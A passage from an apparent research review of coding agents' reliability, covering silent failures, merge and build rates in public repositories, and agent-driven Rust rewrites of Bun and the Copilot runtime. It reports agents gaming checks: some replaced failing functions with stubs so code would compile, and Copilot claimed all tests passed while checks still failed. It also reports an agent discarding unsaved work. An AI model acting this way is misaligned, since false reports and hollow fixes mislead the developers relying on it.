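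Some evidence does show visible failures turning into silent ones. In Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues' tests, compiler feedback nearly doubled the share of Claude Opus 4.8's Rust translations that were correct, but it also nearly doubled the share that compiled and were wrong, from 16.2% to 31.5%. The feedback caused this, not a newer model, though agents nearly always have such feedback. METR's maintainers saw a similar shift from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer model passed the tests much more often, but more of its passing changes failed to do what the task required. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality.

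Other results suggest that silent failures are becoming rarer, as are other kinds of failure. In Mehta's experiment, the number of tasks with five wrong submissions falls from 33 to 19, 7 and 4 when the models are ordered by release date. However, the models come from four companies, and Gemini's low figure partly reflects how often it submitted nothing. Raghavendra and colleagues compared successive versions of one model family on three kinds of work, with 30 tasks of each kind. Every release from Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 to Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 did better than the one before on all three.

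The improvement seems to have continued, since Kinniment and colleagues concluded in November 2026 that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly. But in Hamdi and colleagues' tests of six 2026 models, 29% of the minimal agent's attempts still ended in silent failure, with code that ran without an error and then failed the checks.

Newer models probably produce fewer silent failures on a given task, but these probably make up a growing share of the failures that remain. None of these studies measures this directly. To test it, researchers would have to run old and new models several times on each task in the same unpublished set, using the same agent program. They would then use strong tests and human reviewers to sort every result into correct, visibly failed or silently wrong, and report the number of each per 100 attempts. They would also need data from everyday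 use, because people give harder work to better models, so silent failures per accepted change could rise even if they fall on any fixed set of tasks.

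## What happens to agents' code in public repositories

Many open-source projects keep a public record of every proposed change, the automatic checks on it, and whether the project accepted it. In 2025, projects accepted about 71% of the changes that five coding agents had proposed, and about 75% of the automatic check runs on those changes succeeded. Projects rarely gave a broken build as the reason for rejecting a change. These figures come from ordinary use, where people choose which tasks to give an agent and often edit its code, so they aren't success rates for the agents alone.

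### Pull requests and continuous integration

On GitHub, a person or an agent proposes a change by opening a pull request, which shows the edited lines next to the old ones. The project's maintainers can comment, ask for revisions, merge the change into the project or close the pull request without merging it.

Many projects also use continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests every proposed change. When someone adds code to a pull request, a server fetches the project with the change applied, installs its packages, builds it and runs its tests. The project's programmers describe these steps in files called workflows. GitHub records whether each workflow run succeeded.

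Continuous integration runs record compilation and test failures in real projects. The server normally starts from a clean machine, so a run can catch an undeclared package, and each project decides what counts as passing. But a run can also fail because of a badly formatted line or a broken deployment step. The build log shows the cause, but according to *Where did we fail?* (2026), logs are often available only for a short time. That study had to rebuild 4,248 failed builds with compilation errors, from four projects for embedded devices. The large studies of agents use only the recorded result of each run, so they can't separate compilation errors from other failures.

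Most of these studies also use the same dataset, AIDev, so their findings do not independently confirm one another. The commonly used part of AIDev has 33,596 pull requests by OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, from projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks). The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, before the release of GPT-5.

### Merge rates

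Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, found that projects had merged 71.5% of the pull requests in AIDev. The rate was highest for changes to documentation (84%), continuous integration (79%) and the build system (74%), and lowest for bug fixes (64%) and performance improvements (55%). Codex wrote almost two thirds of the pull requests and so dominates these averages, but all five agents had a higher merge rate for documentation than for bug fixes.

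Each additional failed check on a pull request was associated with about 15% lower odds of merging. From the average merge rate of 71%, that means a drop to 68% with one failed check and to 53% with five. Failed checks may not be the whole cause, since projects that run more checks may also have stricter reviewers.

The agents' merge rates ranged from 82.6% for Codex to 43.0% for Copilot, partly because the products open pull requests at different stages. Copilot opens one when it starts work, so abandoned experiments lower its merge rate. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) describes a developer who asked Copilot for an experimental draft, cancelled the job after seeing the first output and closed the pull request. A Codex user normally sees the finished change before deciding whether to open a pull request.

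Open pull requests also lower these rates, because they count as not merged. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, examined the 8,106 bug fixes in AIDev. Projects had merged 65.0% of them and closed 26.1% without merging, and 8.9% were still open. Copilot and Devin had similar merge rates, 42.4% and 42.9%, but 21.8% of Copilot's fixes were still open, compared with 3.0% of Devin's. Excluding open fixes, the merge rate was 54% for Copilot and 44% for Devin.

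### Reasons for rejection

Both groups also read samples of rejected pull requests and recorded the main reason for each rejection. Ehsani and colleagues read 600 pull requests of all kinds, and Alam and colleagues read 326 bug fixes.

| Main reason | Ehsani and colleagues | Alam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No real review, or closed for inactivity | 38.0% | 13.8% |
| Another pull request did the same work | 23.7% | 22.1% |
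| Failed tests | 16.5%, with builds and deployment | 18.1% |
| Failed build | Included above | 2.1% |
| Failed deployment | Included above | 3.1% |
| Incorrect or incomplete code | 5.7% | 15.3% |
| Other or unknown | 16.2% | 25.5% |

Many rejections say nothing about the code. A maintainer may close a correct fix because somebody else fixed the bug first, for example.

Seven of the 326 closed bug fixes in the sample were rejected mainly because of a broken build. If the sample's shares hold for all closed fixes, broken builds were the main reason for rejecting about 0.6% of the bug fixes that agents proposed, and failed tests for about 4.7%. Alam and colleagues describe their sample as random, but it includes 18 of Claude Code's 25 closed fixes, and a random draw would have included about four. Weighting each agent by its number of closed fixes hardly changes the result, with failed tests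 accounting for 19% of closed fixes and broken builds for 2%.

The share of rejections over failed tests depends heavily on Codex, which accounts for 50 of the 59, while the other four agents account for nine. The share also depends on who classifies the rejections. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), which also uses AIDev, attributes only 6.9% of rejections to failures in continuous integration. It attributes slightly more to the companies behind the agents, for example when Copilot hit a usage limit and stopped.

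Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, examined a sample of 353 rejected pull requests. The agent had clearly failed in 35.7%, the project's workflow was the cause in 31.2%, and no reason was visible in 33.1%. They conclude that agents' failures were not the main cause of rejection. But the agent had failed in 53% of the rejections with a visible reason, so the conclusion depends on why the unexplained third were rejected.

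### Build success by agent

Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, collected 99,930 workflow runs from 31,048 pull requests in AIDev, mainly to find out whether agents break workflows when they edit the workflow files. The edits did not seem to break workflows. Runs succeeded 75.6% of the time for pull requests that changed these files and 74.9% of the time for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

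The success rates of individual agents differed much more, but they depend on which runs a study counts. Shah, Habib and colleagues (2026) used the same dataset in *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows* and ranked the agents very differently. The table gives Ghaleb's figures for pull requests that did not change the workflow files.

| Agent | Pull requests merged | Successful runs, Ghaleb | Successful runs, Shah and colleagues | Runs counted by Shah and colleagues |
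|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | 64.1% | 94.4% | 180 |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 79.1% | 72.4% | 3,031 |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 72.4% | 64.9% | 37 |
| Devin | 53.8% | 81.3% | 77.4% | 43,852 |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 68.8% | 93.3% | 14,179 |

Ghaleb counted cancelled runs as well as successes and failures, so a cancelled run lowers an agent's success rate. Shah and colleagues kept only successes and failures, which removed 13% of their runs. They also kept only runs that the agent had triggered, which left 180 for Codex, the agent with by far the most pull requests. The number is so low probably because Codex users usually open pull requests from their own accounts. Neither ranking is a good measure of which agent writes code that builds.

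A failed run can have causes other than the change being tested. Developers quoted in *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (2026) blamed earlier breakage that nobody had fixed, differences between machines and heavy load on the server. A run also covers only one workflow at one moment. If an agent breaks the build and repairs it before merging, the record contains a failed run even though the merged code builds.

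### Why few changes fail because of a broken build

In the Rust experiments by Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, about 66% of programs written without compiler feedback did not compile. Even if compilation errors caused every unsuccessful run in Ghaleb's data, the compilation failure rate would be only about 25%. Several differences between the two settings probably contribute to the gap.

Agents can usually compile and test their code before they submit it, which removes most compilation errors.

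People also choose which tasks to delegate to agents and which results to submit. About 12% of the pull requests in AIDev are documentation changes, which are unlikely to break a build. Codex users can discard a bad result before it becomes a pull request, in which case it doesn't appear in any dataset.

The agents' changes are generally small and start from code that already works. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) reports median sizes between 61 and 96 changed lines for four of the agents and 495 for Claude Code. The Rust tasks, by contrast, required whole files or programs and were chosen because they often cause compilation errors.

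The languages also differ, with Python, JavaScript and TypeScript the most common in AIDev. Python and JavaScript don't check names before a program runs, so some errors that would fail the build in Rust appear here as test failures or not at all.

No study has measured how much each of these differences matters. The low rate of broken builds is good news for projects that use agents in the same way, but it doesn't show that the underlying models had stopped making compilation errors.

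### Merging is not proof of correctness

Developers also merge agents' code that has failed its checks. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* looked at accepted pull requests where the same developer had given the agent its task and merged the result. For developers who had done less reviewing in the project, 20.0% of these pull requests had failing checks and 19.1% had no checks. For core developers, who had done more reviewing, 16.5% had failing checks and 11.2% had no checks.

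In one case, a developer asked Copilot to convert a set of interface tests. The checks failed. Copilot pushed a new version and reported that all tests were passing, but the checks still failed. After several more attempts, the main checks passed, and the developer accepted the change with two other checks still failing.

Reviews of agents' changes were often light. Peralta and colleagues found no visible feedback or correction in 79.1% of merged pull requests, and in 165 of 167 from Codex. The lack of comments may mean that the change was good or that nobody read it closely. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected many changes that passed a benchmark's tests, so a merge after a light review is weak evidence that the code is correct.

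Human repairs can make agents look better than they are. In the same sample, reviewers added their own commits (saved sets of edits) to 7.7% of the merged pull requests. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* counts every commit without an agent's mark and finds such commits in about a quarter of accepted pull requests. Most of these edits were small. But one pull request that AIDev counts as merged work by Copilot includes 19 commits by a core developer. Copilot had reorganised many files and failed the checks, and the developer then added 1,154 lines and deleted 1,126 to fix type errors and get the tests to pass.

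### Agents and people in the same projects

Comparisons with people's pull requests can mislead if they mix projects. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) studied changes to files that describe servers and networks. Projects merged 87.4% of the pull requests from agents whose involvement was not disclosed and 78.9% of those from people. But within the same project, these agents' merge rate was 4.0 percentage points lower than people's. Their overall rate was higher apparently because they had worked more in projects that accept nearly all pull requests. Where the agent's involvement was disclosed, the gap within projects was 10.4 points, which may reflect worse code, different tasks or reviewers' distrust of agents.

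*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a comparison of pull requests from the same developers. Projects merged the ones made with Claude Code less often than the ones the developers wrote themselves.

Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, looked for potential breaking changes in Python code written by agents and by people. These are changes, such as removing a function or changing its parameters, that can stop other code that uses the function from working. They appeared in 3.45% of agents' file changes and 7.40% of people's. Agents had the higher rate in refactoring (6.72% against 4.36%) and routine maintenance (9.35% against 4.95%). The detection tool doesn't distinguish deliberate changes from accidental ones, and people may do more of the work that requires deliberate ones. Agents' higher rate in refactoring is more worrying, because refactoring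 is supposed to leave behaviour unchanged.

### Repairs and reverts after merging

If merged code is faulty, somebody may later have to fix it or revert (undo) it. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) searched for pull requests that repaired an earlier one within 30 days. They selected later fixes that edited at least one of the same files, then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether each one repaired the earlier change. In a manual check, 90% of the repairs it identified were genuine.

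Over the same period, 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests needed such a repair, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Agents made most of the repairs to their own code.

The difference may be smaller than it looks. The search covered only pull requests in AIDev, which includes only a sample of people's pull requests, so it missed many repairs that people made. This lowers the count more for human code, because people made 89% of the repairs found for human code but only 27% of those found for agents' code. If AIDev contained only half of people's repairs, counting the rest would bring the two rates to within about 10% of each other. For both groups, the search also missed faults that nobody noticed within a month.

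Studies of reverts don't show a consistent disadvantage for agents. Kraishan found signs of a revert within 90 days for 11.5% of people's merged pull requests, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's. The other three agents' rates didn't differ significantly from people's. The method looks for any commit that touches the pull request's most-changed file and has a message suggesting a revert, so it can pick up reverts of unrelated changes. The human pull requests come only from projects that agents also worked on, while Codex's come from many other projects as well. If those other projects are less active, that could explain some of Codex's lower rate.

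Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, compared individual commits in the same projects and found much lower revert rates. Projects reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of people's. In the OpenHands comparison, they reverted 1.38% of the agent's commits and 1.03% of people's. People's revert rate is about seven times as high in Kraishan's study, so the absolute figures mostly reflect the method.

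*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people, all from Python projects and dating from November 2025 or earlier. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most differences were not statistically significant.

Together, these studies suggest that agents' merged code was not dramatically worse than people's in 2025. They can't show that an agent would do as well as a person on the same task, because nobody assigned the tasks at random. Some of the code counted as human was also written by agents. Khosravani and Mockus found that Cursor leaves no trace in commits, and that searching for Claude Code's own account finds only 3.3% of the commits they could link to Claude Code using all their methods. If many of the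 commits attributed to people are agents' work, any real difference between the two groups will look smaller.

### Data on newer agents

Reviewing habits have changed since the period that AIDev covers. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agents' pull requests that projects merged without review fell from more than 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, close to the 14% for people's pull requests. Merge rates from before and after that change therefore aren't directly comparable.

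Pull request data also leaves out much of the agents' work. Claude Code has only 459 pull requests in AIDev, but Khosravani and Mockus had found 886,122 commits with its mark by April 2026. They estimate that counting pull requests misses 79% of the projects whose commits show the use of Claude Code. Code committed directly to a project may never go through a pull request review.

The newest large collection is *GH-AWTrace* (November 2026), which contains 90 days of logs from agents that run inside GitHub Actions. Of its 562,877 logs, 31.7% are from failed runs. This figure is not comparable with Ghaleb's 25%, because the workflows Ghaleb studied were checking code that an agent had written. In *GH-AWTrace*, the agent is itself a step in the workflow, and its job may be reading bug reports, for example. *GH-AWTrace* also warns that a failed run is not necessarily the agent's fault. In one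 log, an agent could not read a report because the connection to GitHub's tools returned an error.

No one seems to have published a count of how often pull requests from the models of late 2026 fail to build, or how often projects later have to repair them. Researchers could produce one by repeating Ghaleb's count on new pull requests, saving the logs before they expire, and sorting the failures into compilation errors, failed tests and problems unrelated to the change.

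## Large rewrites, incidents and developer surveys

In 2026, agents rewrote two large, widely used programs in Rust: Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, and the software behind GitHub's Copilot agent. Both projects had an advantage over most programming tasks because each started with a working program that showed what the new code had to do and came with tests. Bun's Rust version passed all the existing tests, but the rewrite still introduced at least 19 faults.

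### How agents ported Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the port, which used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Sumner created Bun, which has more than 22 million downloads a month, and wrote it in Zig, which requires programmers to manage memory themselves. Many of Bun's crashes came from using memory that the program had already freed, and Rust's compiler rejects most code that does this. The paper is a company's account of its own product, because Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

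The old program had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and listed the results for other agents to use. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude translated the rest. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust version and two others looked for faults in it.

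The first attempt went wrong within about two minutes. One agent set aside unsaved changes, another brought them back, and then an agent ran a command that discards them. Sumner banned these commands, along with slow ones such as compiling, so the agents wrote the whole first version without compiling it, and none of it worked.

Rust compiles a program in units called crates, which can't depend on one another in a circle. The Zig program had been a single unit, so the agents first had to remove circular dependencies between its parts. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, or roughly one for every 50 lines if the code was already close to its later size of 780,000 lines. A single mistake can cause many error messages, though.

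The agents worked through the errors in batches. For each crate, the software ran the compiler once, sorted the messages by file and saved them as a list of jobs. One agent fixed the errors, two reviewed the fixes, and a fourth applied the reviewers' corrections. This stage took 1,610 commits. The agents used the same compiler feedback as in the earlier experiments, but did not get a new compiler report after each edit.

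Some agents were told to get every crate to compile and took this too literally. They replaced functions that contained errors with stubs and added long comments to justify the workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped a few hours later.

Once the code compiled, the compiled parts failed to link into one program. After the agents fixed that, the program crashed on startup. They had to fix the crash before they could start on the tests.

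Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the same tests could check both versions. The Linux suite has 60,624 tests, which make almost 1.4 million individual checks. In the first continuous integration run, 972 of about 4,200 test files failed, and two days later 23 did. Sumner merged the port on May 14, which was 11 days after starting, when every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner also confirmed that the tests were running, and reports that nobody skipped or deleted any.

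The change added just over a million lines, too many for anyone to read closely in that time. Sumner read "a lot of the code" alongside the Zig original and otherwise checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences. When something went wrong, Sumner changed the instructions that produced the code instead of fixing the code by hand.

The reviewing agents caught faults that the compiler had accepted. In one case, the new code asked a C library to close a connection and then freed the connection's memory before the library had finished using it. Rust's compiler accepted this because it does not track what a C library does with memory. The reviewer saw only the changed lines, without the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. Sumner gives three such examples but does not report how many faults the reviewers missed or how many false alarms they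 raised.

### The faults that reached users

Sumner lists 19 known regressions, which are faults in things that used to work, and reports that the team has fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Sumner explains four:

| Cause | Effect |
|---|---|
| A check that Rust leaves out of finished builds contained a call the program needed | Live reloading broke in some React projects |
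| The Zig code ignored a leftover byte at the end of some text, but the Rust function panics | Reading the text crashed the program |
| A placeholder value of 64 remained where the original used 2,048 | Projects with more than about 270,000 file names crashed |
| Rust processed color markers after inserting package names, not before | The package `oxfmt` appeared as `oxfmtr` |

In the first case, the Zig code called a function inside an `assert`, which stops the program if a condition is false. Zig runs that call in every build. The port used Rust's `debug_assert!`, which is left out of release builds along with everything inside it. The call added a file to the list used for live reloading, so reloading worked in debug builds but failed in the release builds that users receive. Only a test that ran a release build and reloaded the right kind of file in a React project could have caught this.

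The compiler could not have caught any of the four faults, because all four are valid Rust. The reviewing agents compared the new code with the old, which is a poor way to find faults in lines that look the same in both. The tests missed the faults because none covered the cases that trigger them. A test for the third fault, for example, would have needed hundreds of thousands of file names.

That fault is the most worrying of the four, because a comment beside the value described it as a temporary stand-in. A search for such comments might have found it, but neither the agents nor Sumner removed it before the merge. The lower limit also exposed an old off-by-one array index in the Zig code. The Rust port panicked there instead of writing past the end of the array and possibly corrupting memory.

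Nineteen regressions in 780,000 lines is about one per 41,000 lines, but that counts only the faults known by July 8, when the Rust version was still a preview. It was already widely used by then, because Claude Code had run on it since June 17. Willison (2026), who is outside Anthropic, confirmed that Claude Code used the Rust version by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in the installed program. Sumner also reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs found in the last Zig release, so users may well have gained more than they lost, although some of those fixes came from work done after the port.

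### Replacing the Copilot runtime piece by piece

GitHub's project was larger and slower. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes moving the program that runs Copilot's agents from TypeScript to 800,000 lines of Rust. The account dates from September, but GitHub had already announced in its August 28 release notes that Copilot's command-line tool ran on the new code (GitHub, 2026).

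Toub's team replaced one component at a time. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, and a connecting layer let the new Rust parts work with the remaining TypeScript. The new code was again judged by whether it behaved like the old program. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) reports that the existing end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole program as a user would, ran against the replacement code throughout.

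If one of those tests fails after a change, the component that just changed is probably the cause. The team also shipped 135 releases along the way, so users tried the early components before the later ones existed, as Engineer's Codex (2026) notes in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*. Bun's users got the whole port at once. Sumner had considered a gradual rewrite but decided against it because it requires temporary connecting code that a team then has to remove.

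Teammates reviewed the agents' work, but *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) notes that no human read all 800,000 lines. This is unsurprising, because the pull requests averaged more than 6,000 lines of new Rust each and together added about 55,000 lines a week. By comparison, the median pull request from most agents in public projects had fewer than 100 changed lines.

A smaller port used a stricter standard. A February post by Willison (2026) quotes the developer who moved parts of LibJS, the JavaScript engine of the Ladybird browser, to Rust with Claude Code and Codex. The old and new versions had to produce byte-for-byte identical output. This comparison works on any input, even without a prewritten correct answer, but it can't reveal differences on untested inputs.

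| | Bun | Copilot runtime | LibJS parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Rust code | About 780,000 lines | Over 800,000 lines | About 25,000 lines |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks | About two weeks |
| Main standard | Existing test suite | Existing end-to-end tests | Identical output from old and new |
| People's part | One engineer ran the agents and read some of the code | One engineer led, and teammates reviewed | The developer chose what to port and steered with hundreds of small prompts |

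Engineer's Codex argues that rewrites suit agents especially well because the existing program serves as the specification, but that agents tend to miss the old program's hidden behavior. Bun's regressions fit that description. A new feature has no old version to compare with, and the people who want it may not have decided how it should behave. Success in a rewrite is therefore weak evidence that agents could build an equally large new program to the same standard.

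The savings are also less certain than the code, because nobody did either job by hand for comparison. Sumner says the port cost about $165,000 in tokens and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. According to a summary by Engineer's Codex, Toub's project used about $120,000 in tokens and took three weeks of his time, compared with a year or two for a whole team. GitHub advertised its port as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović considers this true only in a narrow sense, since teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the runtime to other software.

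These cases show that agents can now produce hundreds of thousands of lines of working Rust when their work is heavily checked. They can't be used to estimate a success rate, because companies have little reason to publish rewrites they abandoned. Anthropic and GitHub also have a reason to publicize successes, since both sell the agents they used.

### Practitioners' observations and surveys

Individual programmers also describe failures that benchmarks may miss. *In Support Of Shitty Types* (Ronacher, 2025) reports that complicated type systems confused coding agents. TypeScript, for example, lets a programmer define a type that is text if another type is a number, and a list otherwise. Some libraries combine many such rules, and when Ronacher's agents ran into errors in them, they guessed and made edits that did not help. In Python, the problem was that type checkers disagree about the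 rules. Agents did better with Go, which has simple types and a compiler that enforces them strictly.

Ronacher also found that adding a type check to the agent's loop made the results worse. The agent first got the program running, discovered its type errors much later, and then used up much of its context (the text a model can take into account at once) fixing them. Checking after every edit used even more context. In 2026, however, Pyrefly's developers found that checking after every edit worked best. The difference may be due to newer models or to the projects, since Pyrefly's gain appeared only in code with many type hints. Ronacher gives no counts, so the observation is worth testing but doesn't settle the disagreement.

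Ronacher thinks that a model needs only a rough idea of each type, and that it matters more for the names in an error message to match those in the code. In Krishnamurthi and Flatt's experiment, replacing the names in the programs with meaningless ones sharply lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's repair rate. This supports Ronacher's view about names, because it suggests that models rely on them.

The agents that ported Bun to Rust cleared about 16,000 errors, even though Rust's type system is complicated. But they used a newer model and had a prepared list of how long each piece of data had to last, which covers one of the hardest parts of Rust's rules, so the port isn't clearly a counterexample to the main claim.

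Surveys can gather experiences like Ronacher's from thousands of developers, so the results depend less on any one person's projects. But surveys measure opinions and reported habits. Developers who say they always check generated code may mean that they read it closely, glance at the changed lines or run the tests once. Surveys are especially poor at counting silent failures, because developers can report only the ones they have noticed.
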